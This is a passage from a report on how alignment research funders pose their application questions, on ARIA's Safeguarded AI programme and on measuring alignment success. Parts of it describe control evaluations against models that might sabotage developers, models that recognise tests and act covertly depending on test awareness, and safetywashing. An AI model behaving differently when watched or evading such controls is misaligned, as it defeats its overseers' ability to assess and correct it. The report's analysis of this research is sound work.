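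Effective Thesis accepts that the concrete effects of exploratory research are hard to predict but still recommends writing a theory of change. The aim can be intermediate, such as a result that other researchers build on. Its guide uses a distinction from Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance. In his "product model", research is valuable because it answers a specific important question. In an "asset model", it also builds expertise, networks and shared knowledge that will help a research community respond to problems it can't yet foresee. The asset model suits young fields whose future problems are unclear.

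Leaving out these indirect effects would undervalue the detector project. The team has only a 0.17 probability of completing its original chain, but it may train two researchers and produce a set of test scenarios even if no developer installs the detector. For students and trainees, such benefits may be most of a project's value. Aird says that a project's impact often comes mostly or entirely through its author's later work.

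But researchers can claim some indirect effects for almost any project, so these effects should influence the choice only when they differ between the options. For example, one project might come with a much better mentor or produce data that many other teams need.

A researcher can name signs of failure for indirect effects too. Someone who proposes a new mathematical definition of agency can't say which safeguard it will lead to, but can predict that at least two other groups will use the definition within two years. If nobody does, the work may still matter later, but the researcher would need a new reason to expect that.

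## What do funders of alignment research ask applicants?

Funders of alignment research almost always ask what a project is for and what it will cost, but they seldom ask applicants to name a test that would show whether it succeeded. Some funders also publish a list of problems they want people to solve, which answers part of the Heilmeier Catechism for applicants. An applicant who picks a problem from the list hardly has to argue that it matters, while one with an unusual idea has to make the whole case in a few hundred words.

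### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It planned to give most projects between £50,000 and £1 million.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the institute's first step, an expression of interest. Applicants had 500 words to explain what problem they wanted to solve, why it was important, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. They had another 500 words for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier outputs. The form's first suggested prompt, "What problem are you aiming to solve?", is almost exactly the question Vincent Sabio wanted to add to the Catechism.

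Reviewers assessed these answers on five criteria:

- *Relevance.* Does the proposal define its problem well and fit the institute's research priorities?
- *Feasibility.* Are the objectives, methods and schedule realistic, and has the team considered what might go wrong?
- *Innovation.* Does the work go beyond incremental improvements?
- *Actionability.* Will it produce tangible outputs, and how will they reach people who could use them?
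- *Team and resources.* Do the researchers have the expertise and record to deliver, and is the budget reasonable?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The short first-stage form therefore eliminated about seven in eight applicants, and most of those who passed it won a grant. In ARPA-E's first call, by contrast, only about one in nine of the full, second-stage applications succeeded.

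The published timetable gave reviewers one week to assess the expressions of interest. If 800 applicants had each used their full word allowance, reviewers would have had almost a million words to read. When reviewers have so little time, a proposal that makes sense on first reading has a large advantage.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to work with a "research sponsor" on the full application, refining the project's theory of change, plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the applications, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so the five published criteria did not fully determine who won.

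The institute pays grant holders monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. At the end of a project, staff review a final report to check whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. The monthly reports give the institute regular chances to notice problems, but meeting a milestone doesn't necessarily show that the research is working. In the invented deception detector project, the team could meet the milestone "finish the test scenarios by March" even if the detector turned out to be useless. Because payment is in arrears, a small non-profit has to cover at least a month's salaries from other funds, although the institute will consider paying in advance in exceptional cases.

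### Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

The first application was 300 words, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. They then asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. For small grants, this information and a short video call were usually enough. For larger grants, staff wanted to discuss their biggest concerns further.

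An applicant could manage with 300 words because the funder had already done much of the arguing. It described 21 research areas and the reasons for studying them, and ranked the areas by its own interest:

- It was especially eager to fund eight of them. One was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system tried to sabotage its developers.
- It set a high bar for three. These were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.
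- The other ten were in between.

A longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), added eligibility criteria, preferences and example projects for individual areas. A proposal for a control evaluation had to include a team designing safeguards, a team trying to defeat them, and realistic tasks that would give a malicious model a chance to do harm. Researchers working on "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) had to test whether an attacker with full access to the model's weights could recover that knowledge.

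The unlearning requirement uses a test written by the funder, so teams can't choose an easy one and their results are easier to compare. But if the test is badly chosen, every project in the area will have the same flaw.

Coefficient's staff also do work that other funders leave to applicants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement with the technical safety team that includes writing assessments of how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interviewing outside experts, and pitching neglected work to people who might do it. Drafting one section of a future call usually takes a long literature review and many conversations, much like the preparation an ARPA-E manager does before proposing a programme. This work means somebody asks whether a project would happen anyway, although the 2025 call did not include that question for applicants.

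A funder that decides so much in advance can become overconfident. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger warns against believing that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

The same organisation used more general criteria for AI policy. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. General criteria suit a field where the funder does not know what the best project will look like, but they give applicants less help designing one.

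### Three smaller funders

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) explains its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers prefer applicants with a clear theory of change and a record of good work, though they will fund a vaguer case if the project seems promising enough. They also consider what extra money would achieve and what other funders would learn from the grant. Members of the team earlier funded Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, partly to find out whether the videos would work, when other funders doubted the value of such communication. They now consider that grant one of their better ones.

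The ARM Fund pays unusual attention to whether a project could do harm. It tries to reject work that might speed up AI progress considerably, or that could encourage complacency by making a dangerous system look safe.

One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, then others add their scores. The fund approves a grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Averaging can work against another of the fund's aims, backing risky projects that could have very large benefits. Suppose two managers score a proposal 5 and a third scores it −3. The average is about 2.3, so the fund rejects it. A proposal that all three score 3 would pass a threshold of 2.5. ARPA-E's managers, by contrast, tended to favour proposals that had a champion.

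Averaging is easier to defend when the low score reflects possible harm, because one manager may have seen a danger that the others missed. The fund could score harm separately, so that a manager who merely doubted that a project would work could not block it so easily.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, defines its scope through scientific questions. For example, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector when deciding whether to release a model, and what would falsify the claim that the detector is reliable enough. These are research topics, and a project on how to falsify safety claims may still lack a test of its own success. The foundation also welcomes proposals that match none of its questions if they clearly advance the same scientific aims. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*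 offered two sizes of grant, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, spends $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year on approaches to AI safety that it considers underexplored. It looks for speculative projects that could make a large difference even if very advanced AI arrives soon. In *Secure AI Grant*, the institute also asks companies to explain why they need a grant, which is similar to ARPA-E's question about why nobody else will pay. At least three technical advisers review each application, and the institute then interviews the applicants it wants to consider further.

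### How the forms compare with the Catechism

The table compares each funder's published guidance with the eight questions. A dash means that the guidance does not cover the question, although staff may still ask it in an interview or on a later form.

| Catechism question | Alignment Project | Coefficient (2025 call) | ARM Fund | Schmidt | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Problem and objectives | Research plan | Part of the theory of change | Must advance a listed scientific aim | Must fit a focus area |
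| Current practice and its limits | Gaps in existing knowledge | Funder describes them | — | Funder describes them | — |
| What is new, and why it should work | Novelty and feasibility | New approach, in one area | — | — | Prefers underexplored approaches |
| Who cares? | Route to users | Funder explains; may ask applicants | Theory of change | Funder explains | Impact if advanced AI comes soon |
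| Risks | Risks and remedies | Discussed for larger grants | Accepts high risk of failure; screens for harm | — | Accepts high risk of failure |
| Cost | Budget with reasons | Budget | Staff assess it | Two size bands | Limit on overheads |
| Duration | Timeline | Timeline | — | One to three years | — |
| Exams | Milestones and final report | Funder sets tests in some areas | — | — | Progress reports |

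The biggest gap is in the last row. No funder in the table asks applicants to name a result that would show halfway through that the project is failing. Leaving this off a first form may be reasonable, because researchers often can't set a sensible target before a pilot. ARPA-E negotiates milestones after selecting a project. The Alignment Project's four weeks with a sponsor would be a natural time to do the same, since the team and someone outside it are already discussing the plan in detail.

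Applicants also seldom have to explain why their idea should work. Asking whether the idea is new doesn't help, since many ideas are untried because they are bad. The Alignment Project comes closest to asking this by combining innovation with feasibility, but a feasible plan is only one that the team can carry out, and they could complete it and find that the idea was wrong.

Two topics that the Catechism omits are more common: the applicant's record and the project's potential for harm. The Alignment Project and the ARM Fund both consider the applicant's record. The ARM Fund also screens technical projects for harm, and six of the 15 questions on the x-risk sheet are about harm. The other funders may well consider harm privately, but applicants who have to answer a question about it in advance have a chance to change the project.

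### What came of the funding rounds

The Alignment Project announced its first awards in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries and the applicants from 42. New partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, brought the total funding to £27 million. That is an average of about £450,000 per project if the 60 projects received all of it.

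The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer, but now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to a notice in *The Alignment Project*. It still expects to offer other academic grants. A second application form would have shown which questions the institute thought worth changing after reading 800 applications.

Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger says the 2025 call helped achieve this, as did a new approval process that let staff act faster. The total covers all of the organisation's technical safety grants, so we can't tell from it how much went to people who answered the call.

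Staff also kept the form open for three months after the April deadline for applicants they had told to "revise and resubmit". The original version, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), said staff hoped to decide within about two months of an application, but they later counted the two months from the full proposal.

In its call *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closes on 31 October 2026, Foresight Institute now gives priority to projects built around AI whose members want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. It offers money, office space and computing power. This may suit people who learn a lot from one another, but where researchers are willing to work is little evidence of the quality of their ideas.

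None of these funders seems to have published an evaluation of whether its questions identified better projects. It is too early to judge the results of the Alignment Project, whose grants are less than a year old. But the institute could use the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down as a comparison group, since they passed the same first stage as the winners and had the same help from sponsors. By following both groups for a few years, it could learn whether the proposals the panel chose were better than the ones it rejected, as long as it accounted for the money the winners received.

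That comparison would not test the first form, which removed about 700 applicants. To test it, the institute would have to fund a few proposals the form eliminated, or at least find out what became of them.

### Do short forms favour legible work?

Critics often complain that application forms favour work whose value is easy to see over conceptual work whose value depends on a long chain of reasoning. Suppose one researcher wants to run a control evaluation and another wants a better definition of what it means for an AI system to have a goal. The first can cite the funder's own explanation of why control evaluations matter and then describe the experiment. The second has to explain that existing definitions fail, that the failure matters for safety, that a better definition is possible and that somebody could use it. At 75 words each, these four points would fill a 300-word application and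 leave no room to describe the project.

Coefficient's ranking of research areas supports the complaint. Staff set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual work and entirely new approaches, and advised applicants to avoid all three if they had a choice. Yet staff also called it an "important and salient possibility" that no current approach would be enough to align superintelligent systems, so they did not rank the areas by importance alone. They acknowledged a bias towards areas their evaluators knew.

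Some funders turn down work because they can't judge it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a general grants programme that funded 42 of 654 applications. The organiser told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. In some of these cases, the evaluators could not examine the idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it.

A high bar can still be reasonable when reviewers are likely to make mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 conceptual proposals are excellent, and that reviewers recognise half of these but also mistake 10% of the rest for excellent. They would pick about 12 proposals, only two or three of them excellent. Reviewers who knew the subject better might make that mistake with only 2% of the rest. They would then pick four or five proposals, more than half of them excellent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that finding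 better reviewers would help more than lowering the bar.

The first Alignment Project awards are evidence against the broadest version of the complaint. The 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. In one, economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. In another, two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

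However, these are well-known academics using established tools, and the institute picked them to illustrate the range of its awards. Reviewers can recognise good economics even if they are unsure how it will help with alignment. An unknown researcher in agent foundations, working on a concept with no accepted method, would probably have a much harder time. The "actionability" criterion would add to the difficulty because it favours tangible outputs that meet the needs of industry or regulators.

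### What funders do about it

The simplest remedy is to consider an applicant's record. A reviewer who can't follow an applicant's argument may still know that the applicant's earlier arguments turned out to be right. This does little to help newcomers, who are likely to make up much of a young field. The ARM Fund tries not to exclude them, so it also accepts other signs that they may do great work, but a reviewer who has met the applicant will find these signs more easily than one who has only read the form.

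Helping applicants revise their proposals should benefit people who have good ideas but explain them badly, though the timing of the help matters more here than the amount. The Alignment Project gave applicants four weeks with a sponsor, but only after the short form had eliminated most of them. Coefficient offered less help, but it could tell people to revise their first 300 words and try again. A conceptual researcher whose idea sounded strange in the first draft therefore had a better chance to explain it again under Coefficient's system.

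Revision can also do harm. A sponsor who knows what the panel likes may steer an odd project towards something more ordinary. The final proposal will then be clearer, but it may have lost the idea that made it worth funding.

Other grants support people or organisations rather than specific projects. The 2025 call included start-up money for new academic laboratories and general support for research groups. Berger gives MATS as one example of an early bet that succeeded. It was a student side project when Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and it ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

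A funder whose form required specific deliverables might have rejected MATS in 2019. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and early grants to groups that achieved nothing are easy to forget. A funder would have to count the failures of both approaches to know whether backing people works better than backing projects.

Letting one person decide is another way to fund an idea that a committee would find too strange. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives money to "regrantors" who independently choose what to fund. It made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 overview of funders. The average grant was about $26,000, so a regrantor's mistake costs much less than a bad choice by a large foundation. Individual donors who know a specialised subject well can also fund such ideas with their own money.

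The *Bulletin* also reports that Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. Conceptual researchers can therefore get money from the largest funder without having to fit their case into a form, if someone on its staff knows and understands their work. Researchers the staff don't know still have to apply through the form.

Small funders with unusual tastes give such researchers another chance. Foresight has funded a project on "embedded agency", the study of AI systems that are part of the world they are trying to change and can alter themselves. The researcher planned to study the problem in simple mathematical settings and hoped to clear up confusion about it before it became a danger in real systems. The proposal explained in a few sentences why the problem mattered and where the work would start, though it did not promise a tool that an AI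 company could install.

That is probably as much as a first application form should require of conceptual work. A researcher who can't yet name a user or a numerical target can still say which question is confusing and what a clearer answer would change. A specialist could then question the applicant about the reasoning for an hour, which would test it much better than another 500 words of writing. Interviewing all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project would have taken one specialist about 20 working weeks, but the institute could have interviewed the 50 whose proposals most divided its reviewers in a little over a week.

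## What happened when an ARPA-style agency funded AI safety?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, launched an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The programme has £59 million, according to its home page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's directors published a goal, a theory of change and a planned final demonstration. By late 2026 they had revised all three, mainly because AI had improved faster than they expected.

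### Proofs in place of tests

Developers usually check an AI model by asking it a fixed set of questions, or by having skilled people try to make it misbehave. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that these tests can reveal a problem, but that passing them gives little assurance about questions nobody asked. Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was the programme's first director. He wanted a proven limit on the probability of harm across a range of situations too large to test one by one.

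He proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only if there is a proof that its behaviour will stay within agreed limits. Suppose an AI system controls the batteries that keep an electricity grid stable. The gatekeeper needs three things:

- *A world model.* Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical description of how demand, wind power and the batteries affect the grid, and how uncertain each of them is. People must be able to read and audit it.
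- *A specification.* This is a precise safety requirement, such as a chance of less than one in a million that the grid will fail this week.
- *A certificate.* An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model, and a small, separate program checks the proof.

If the proof fails, a simpler backup controller can take over.

The separate checker allows people to use an AI system they don't trust, because finding a proof may be extremely hard while checking it is mechanical. One kind of certificate, called a supermartingale, is a formula *V* that gives every state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. The checker must confirm that every failed state scores at least 1. It must also confirm that, from any other state, the expected score one step later is no higher than the present score. If both hold, then:

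P(the grid fails) ≤ *V*(starting state)

A grid that starts with a score of 0.0000005 therefore has at most a one-in-two-million chance of failing, which meets the specification. This bound holds regardless of how the AI system found the formula.

The AI system may also fail to find a proof that exists. ARIA accepts this in *Clarification questions*, a set of answers for applicants, and hopes that better AI will make such failures rare enough for practical use.

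### How the thesis answers the Catechism

Dalrymple's thesis addresses most of the questions in the Heilmeier Catechism, though he did not organise it around them. The table combines the thesis with ARIA's figures for cost and duration.

| Catechism question | Answer for Safeguarded AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Aim | Show that AI can do valuable work under proven limits on risk |
| Current practice and its limits | Tests and attempts to provoke misbehaviour, which cover only what somebody tries |
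| What is new, and why it should work | AI itself helps to write the world models and find the proofs |
| Who cares? | Operators of power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and phone networks, and everyone at risk from uncontrolled AI |
| Risks | Safety may be impossible to specify, certified systems may be uncompetitive, and people may not adopt them or may misuse the tools |
| Cost | £59 million |
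| Duration | To the end of 2027 |
| Exams | A final demonstration that beats existing operations on both performance and robustness |

The answer on risks shaped the whole programme. Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each meant to disprove a claim that sceptics make:

- *Scaffolding* covered the theory, software and user tools. Sceptics say that nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world. The programme would build a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to model things like power grids and epidemics.
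- *Machine learning* addressed the claim that a provably safe AI system would be uncompetitive. A team would train a controller with proven risk limits and show, in simulation, that it outperformed controllers without them.
- *Applications* addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they worked. The planned answer was an organisation running one in its real operations.

The final demonstration had to be in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped it would also persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He modelled this as a game in which the players' willingness to cooperate depends on how long they must wait and how much money they can make meanwhile. He estimated that players currently expect 30 years of research for 3% of the value of unconstrained AI. A successful programme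 would change this to about 13 years and 6%, enough to make cooperation rational in his model.

These figures are guesses about what powerful people believe, so they are much harder to test than a controller. A company could admire a safer power grid and still not want to restrict its own AI.

### The first call for proposals

The first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), opened on 11 April 2024. It offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 projects on the mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA started with this work because most of the thesis depended on progress in it.

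The call's "technical metrics" are mostly a list of things that the eventual languages should be able to do:

- represent many kinds of system, from differential equations to probabilistic models;
- combine known probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can put a number on;
- check at least two kinds of proof certificate;
- handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box;
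- update a proof after a small change to the model, without starting again.

No project had to do all of this. Applicants had to choose a problem that might be critical to the whole, explain where earlier work fell short, and compare two or three approaches. They also had to say how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money.

ARIA wanted each problem defined by "formal criteria", which it later explained as the theorems that applicants hoped to prove. This is an unusually clear test for basic research, since other mathematicians can check whether a team has proved its theorem. The test works less well if the theorem turns out to be useless, so ARIA planned a confidential survey twice a year asking its researchers whether they used one another's results. It wanted to approximate each project's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a member adds to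 a group, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. A survey of peers can approximate this only roughly, and it may undervalue a project whose results other teams are not yet ready to use.

Reviewers considered six criteria:

- *Worth shooting for.* Does the project add something important to the programme, at a reasonable cost?
- *Differentiated.* Is it different from work that others already fund?
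- *Well-defined.* Are the tasks, reasoning and deliverables clear and feasible?
- *Responsible.* Does the team have a plan for ethical, legal and regulatory risks?
- *Intrinsic motivation.* Does the team know the problem deeply and want to solve it?
- *Benefit to the UK.* This applied only to applicants from abroad.

ARIA expected good proposals to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. Expert reviewers advised, but the programme director led the selection and considered how the projects fitted together. Researchers who found they had chosen the wrong problem could change course after discussing it with the director.

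### What changed, and why

Within months, ARIA began to change the plan.

| When | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Applications call moves from last to second | Outside feedback |
| 2024 | Machine-learning area also accepts methods that guarantee accuracy only in the long run | To include more approaches |
| November 2025 | ARIA stops choosing a machine-learning team, and £18 million later goes to tools | Faster AI progress |
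| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the next call for physical applications and turns to cybersecurity | Faster AI progress |
| By May 2026 | Nora Ammann replaces Dalrymple, who becomes technical adviser | Dalrymple's decision |
| May 2026 | Stronger defences replace international agreement as the route to impact | Timely agreement looks less likely |

The 2024 change of order is the best example of a standard question improving the plan. People who commented on the first version of the thesis worried about whether anyone could apply the tools. ARIA therefore decided to fund possible users early, so that they could tell the other teams what they needed. This meant asking the Catechism's question "Who cares?" before the expensive work began. HASH, a start-up, then interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and used what it learned to identify promising applications.

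AI progress caused the largest change. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money, to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) announced the first stage in April 2025, which paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 until the end of 2027, reporting against technical milestones that ARIA expected applicants to propose.

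Dalrymple described the decision to stop in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would probably choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple admitted he had not thought of this. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

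The main work had not begun, so no missed technical target prompted this decision. But ARIA requires every programme to seek something that is unlikely to happen without the agency. In 2024 the machine-learning work seemed to meet that condition, but by late 2025 it no longer did because of AI progress. Even then, it took a colleague's suggestion to prompt the decision.

Stopping before the award saved far more money than the preparation had cost, but up to five teams still had proposals that nobody would fund. The decision to stop also came 21 months after the first version of the thesis. When AI is changing this quickly, a funder should probably check again just before committing the money that a project is still needed.

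The switch to cybersecurity had a different cause. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service, but this could reduce the danger only if developers kept their riskiest systems behind the controls it demonstrated. In early 2026 ARIA announced that AI progress had "falsified" the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. The theory projects would never have revealed this, because their teams could have proved every theorem they promised even if the assumption that made the theorems useful was false.

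Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), sets a different aim. AI now writes software much faster than people can check it, so ARIA wants tools that let large groups of AI agents produce software along with proofs that it is correct. The immediate purpose is to protect important computer systems against attack.

### The cybersecurity call and its DARPA precedent

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, proposes to test the hypothesis that AI can make formally verified cyber defence "practical at scale". Formal verification means proving that software meets its specification. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and ARIA expects attackers to benefit from similar abilities.

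Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent team attacks it for a week, and in the last week everyone reviews the results and chooses the next target. Teams therefore face exams much more often than they would with the usual mid-term and final. ARIA judges each project on, among other things, how complete its specification is, how realistic its assumptions about attackers are, how well it survives the attacks and whether anyone is likely to use it.

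The call still sets no numerical threshold for rejecting the hypothesis, but it does contain a possible baseline. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that pace, three people could verify about 120 lines in six weeks. ARIA could have chosen a multiple of this rate and said that if teams verified code of similar difficulty more slowly, it would conclude that AI had not made verification practical.

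The main precedent is a DARPA programme called HACMS, which used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs from the software that controls vehicles. Attackers tried to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter, which made the test easy for outsiders to understand. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks. HACMS is good evidence that proofs can make ordinary software more secure, but it did not test whether anyone can prove that an advanced AI system is safe. ARIA is not a neutral judge of the programme's success, since Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

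ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams and has since announced eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from software that contains AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open to new teams. ARIA first expected to review later applications about once a month, but by December 2026 its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, listed quarterly reviews.

### Have the sceptics been answered?

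The most basic doubt concerns the world model, because a proof covers only what the model includes. If the model of the power grid leaves out a type of equipment failure, the controller can have a perfect proof and still cause a blackout. The limit on the real risk is roughly:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm within the model) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

Suppose the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The limit on the total risk is then about 1%. A stronger proof would hardly change that, so the engineers would do better to improve the model.

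ARIA replies that a proof should hold for a whole class of possible models rather than one. The programme also plans tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that raise an alarm when incoming data no longer fit the model. These measures should reduce the second term, but nobody can prove that it is small. The cybersecurity call acknowledges the same limitation, warning that a specification may be incomplete and that attackers may use routes the team did not consider. The problem is smaller for software, because its possible behaviour is easier to define than a power grid's, but a proof about a program's code still does not protect against an employee who gives away a password.

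The other two doubts from 2024 remain mostly unanswered. The machine-learning team was supposed to show that certified controllers could outperform ordinary ones, but ARIA cancelled that work before it began. ARIA also dropped the call meant to advance physical applications. The cybersecurity projects may show that companies will adopt verified software. ARIA gives teams a strong reason to pursue adoption, because it may reassign the commercial rights or require a team to make its work openly available if the team has taken no steps towards use within 12 months of finishing. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may issue another applications call in 2027.

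The change of direction also raises a new doubt about how much the programme still contributes to alignment. A verified firewall protects a water company from attackers, including AI systems, but does not make any AI system pursue what its developers intend. Dalrymple suggests the programme could help more directly if AI companies trained models on its open-source tools, because a proof checker requires code to be correct in every case and is therefore harder to cheat than a set of tests. He calls this a "win-win", since models with better formal reasoning would also make the tools more useful.

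By the standards of the x-risk sheet, this is also a capabilities externality, because formal reasoning is a general skill. The externality may be acceptable because companies already train models to reason and the checker mainly makes cheating harder, but ARIA would need to argue this explicitly. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple was more cautious about a related risk. He expected the machine-learning work to make AI easier to misuse, so he wanted it done under strict security, while the tools would be public.

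Ammann also acknowledges that proofs do not remove the need for alignment. People don't have to trust the AI agents blindly, but how much work they can delegate still depends on the agents' reliability. An agent that helps write a specification could leave out an important requirement, and the checker would then accept a proof based on the incomplete specification.

### What one programme can show about selection

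Safeguarded AI can't show whether ARIA's questions and criteria selected better projects, because no similar programme chose projects without them. The status of the projects doesn't help much either. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, but a closed project may have failed or reached the end of its contract.

The programme ends in late 2027, and whether it has succeeded will depend on which version of the goal people use. The 2024 thesis called for a demonstration in a field worth billions of pounds. Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime as "credible proof points" and the tools behind them, and expects the most important applications to come from other people after it ends. That may be the right aim now, but it is easier to meet by 2027. ARIA published both versions, so outsiders can judge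 the programme by either.

The case shows that a funder can ask sensible questions and get sensible answers that go out of date within two years. Discretion helped ARIA respond, because three senior people could stop an £18 million competition after two conversations. A funder bound by its original scoring rules might have made the award anyway.

It is still unclear whether cancelling the competition was right, but ARIA could find out without spending much. It could ask the teams that competed for the milestones they had drafted, then check at the end of 2027 how many of those milestones general-purpose models can meet using the programme's tools. If the models can meet most of them, ARIA was right to expect that the work would happen without its money. If they can meet only a few, funding a team might have been worthwhile.

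## Can an alignment project say in advance what would count as success?

Few alignment projects have a test of success as clear as the theorems ARIA's mathematicians set out to prove. Researchers on most projects can name a result that would show their method fails, but hardly any can name one that would show it works on the AI systems people worry about most.

### Why a good result may mean little

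Alignment researchers want methods that will work on systems more capable than any they can test today. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls this a central challenge, because the work must be possible now and useful to developers later. A method may keep a model honest while people can check its answers, then fail when a more capable model gives answers they can't check.

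One partial solution is "sandwiching". Non-experts use the alignment method being tested to supervise a model on a subject they don't know well, and researchers compare the results with what experts achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists sandwiching among its options but warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people find easy to oversee, which would hide failures on other tasks.

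A model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that UK AISI asked Anthropic's models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

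Recognising a test can distort a model's results in either direction and by an uncertain amount, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to its score. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it can tell that its actions there have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested in its reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

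This has already affected real assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and broadly agreed with it. METR disagreed mainly about how much the alignment assessment could detect, partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

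### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model can also do well on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's general ability score. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

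| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY), used in research on supervising AI | +0.89 |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | +0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
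| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
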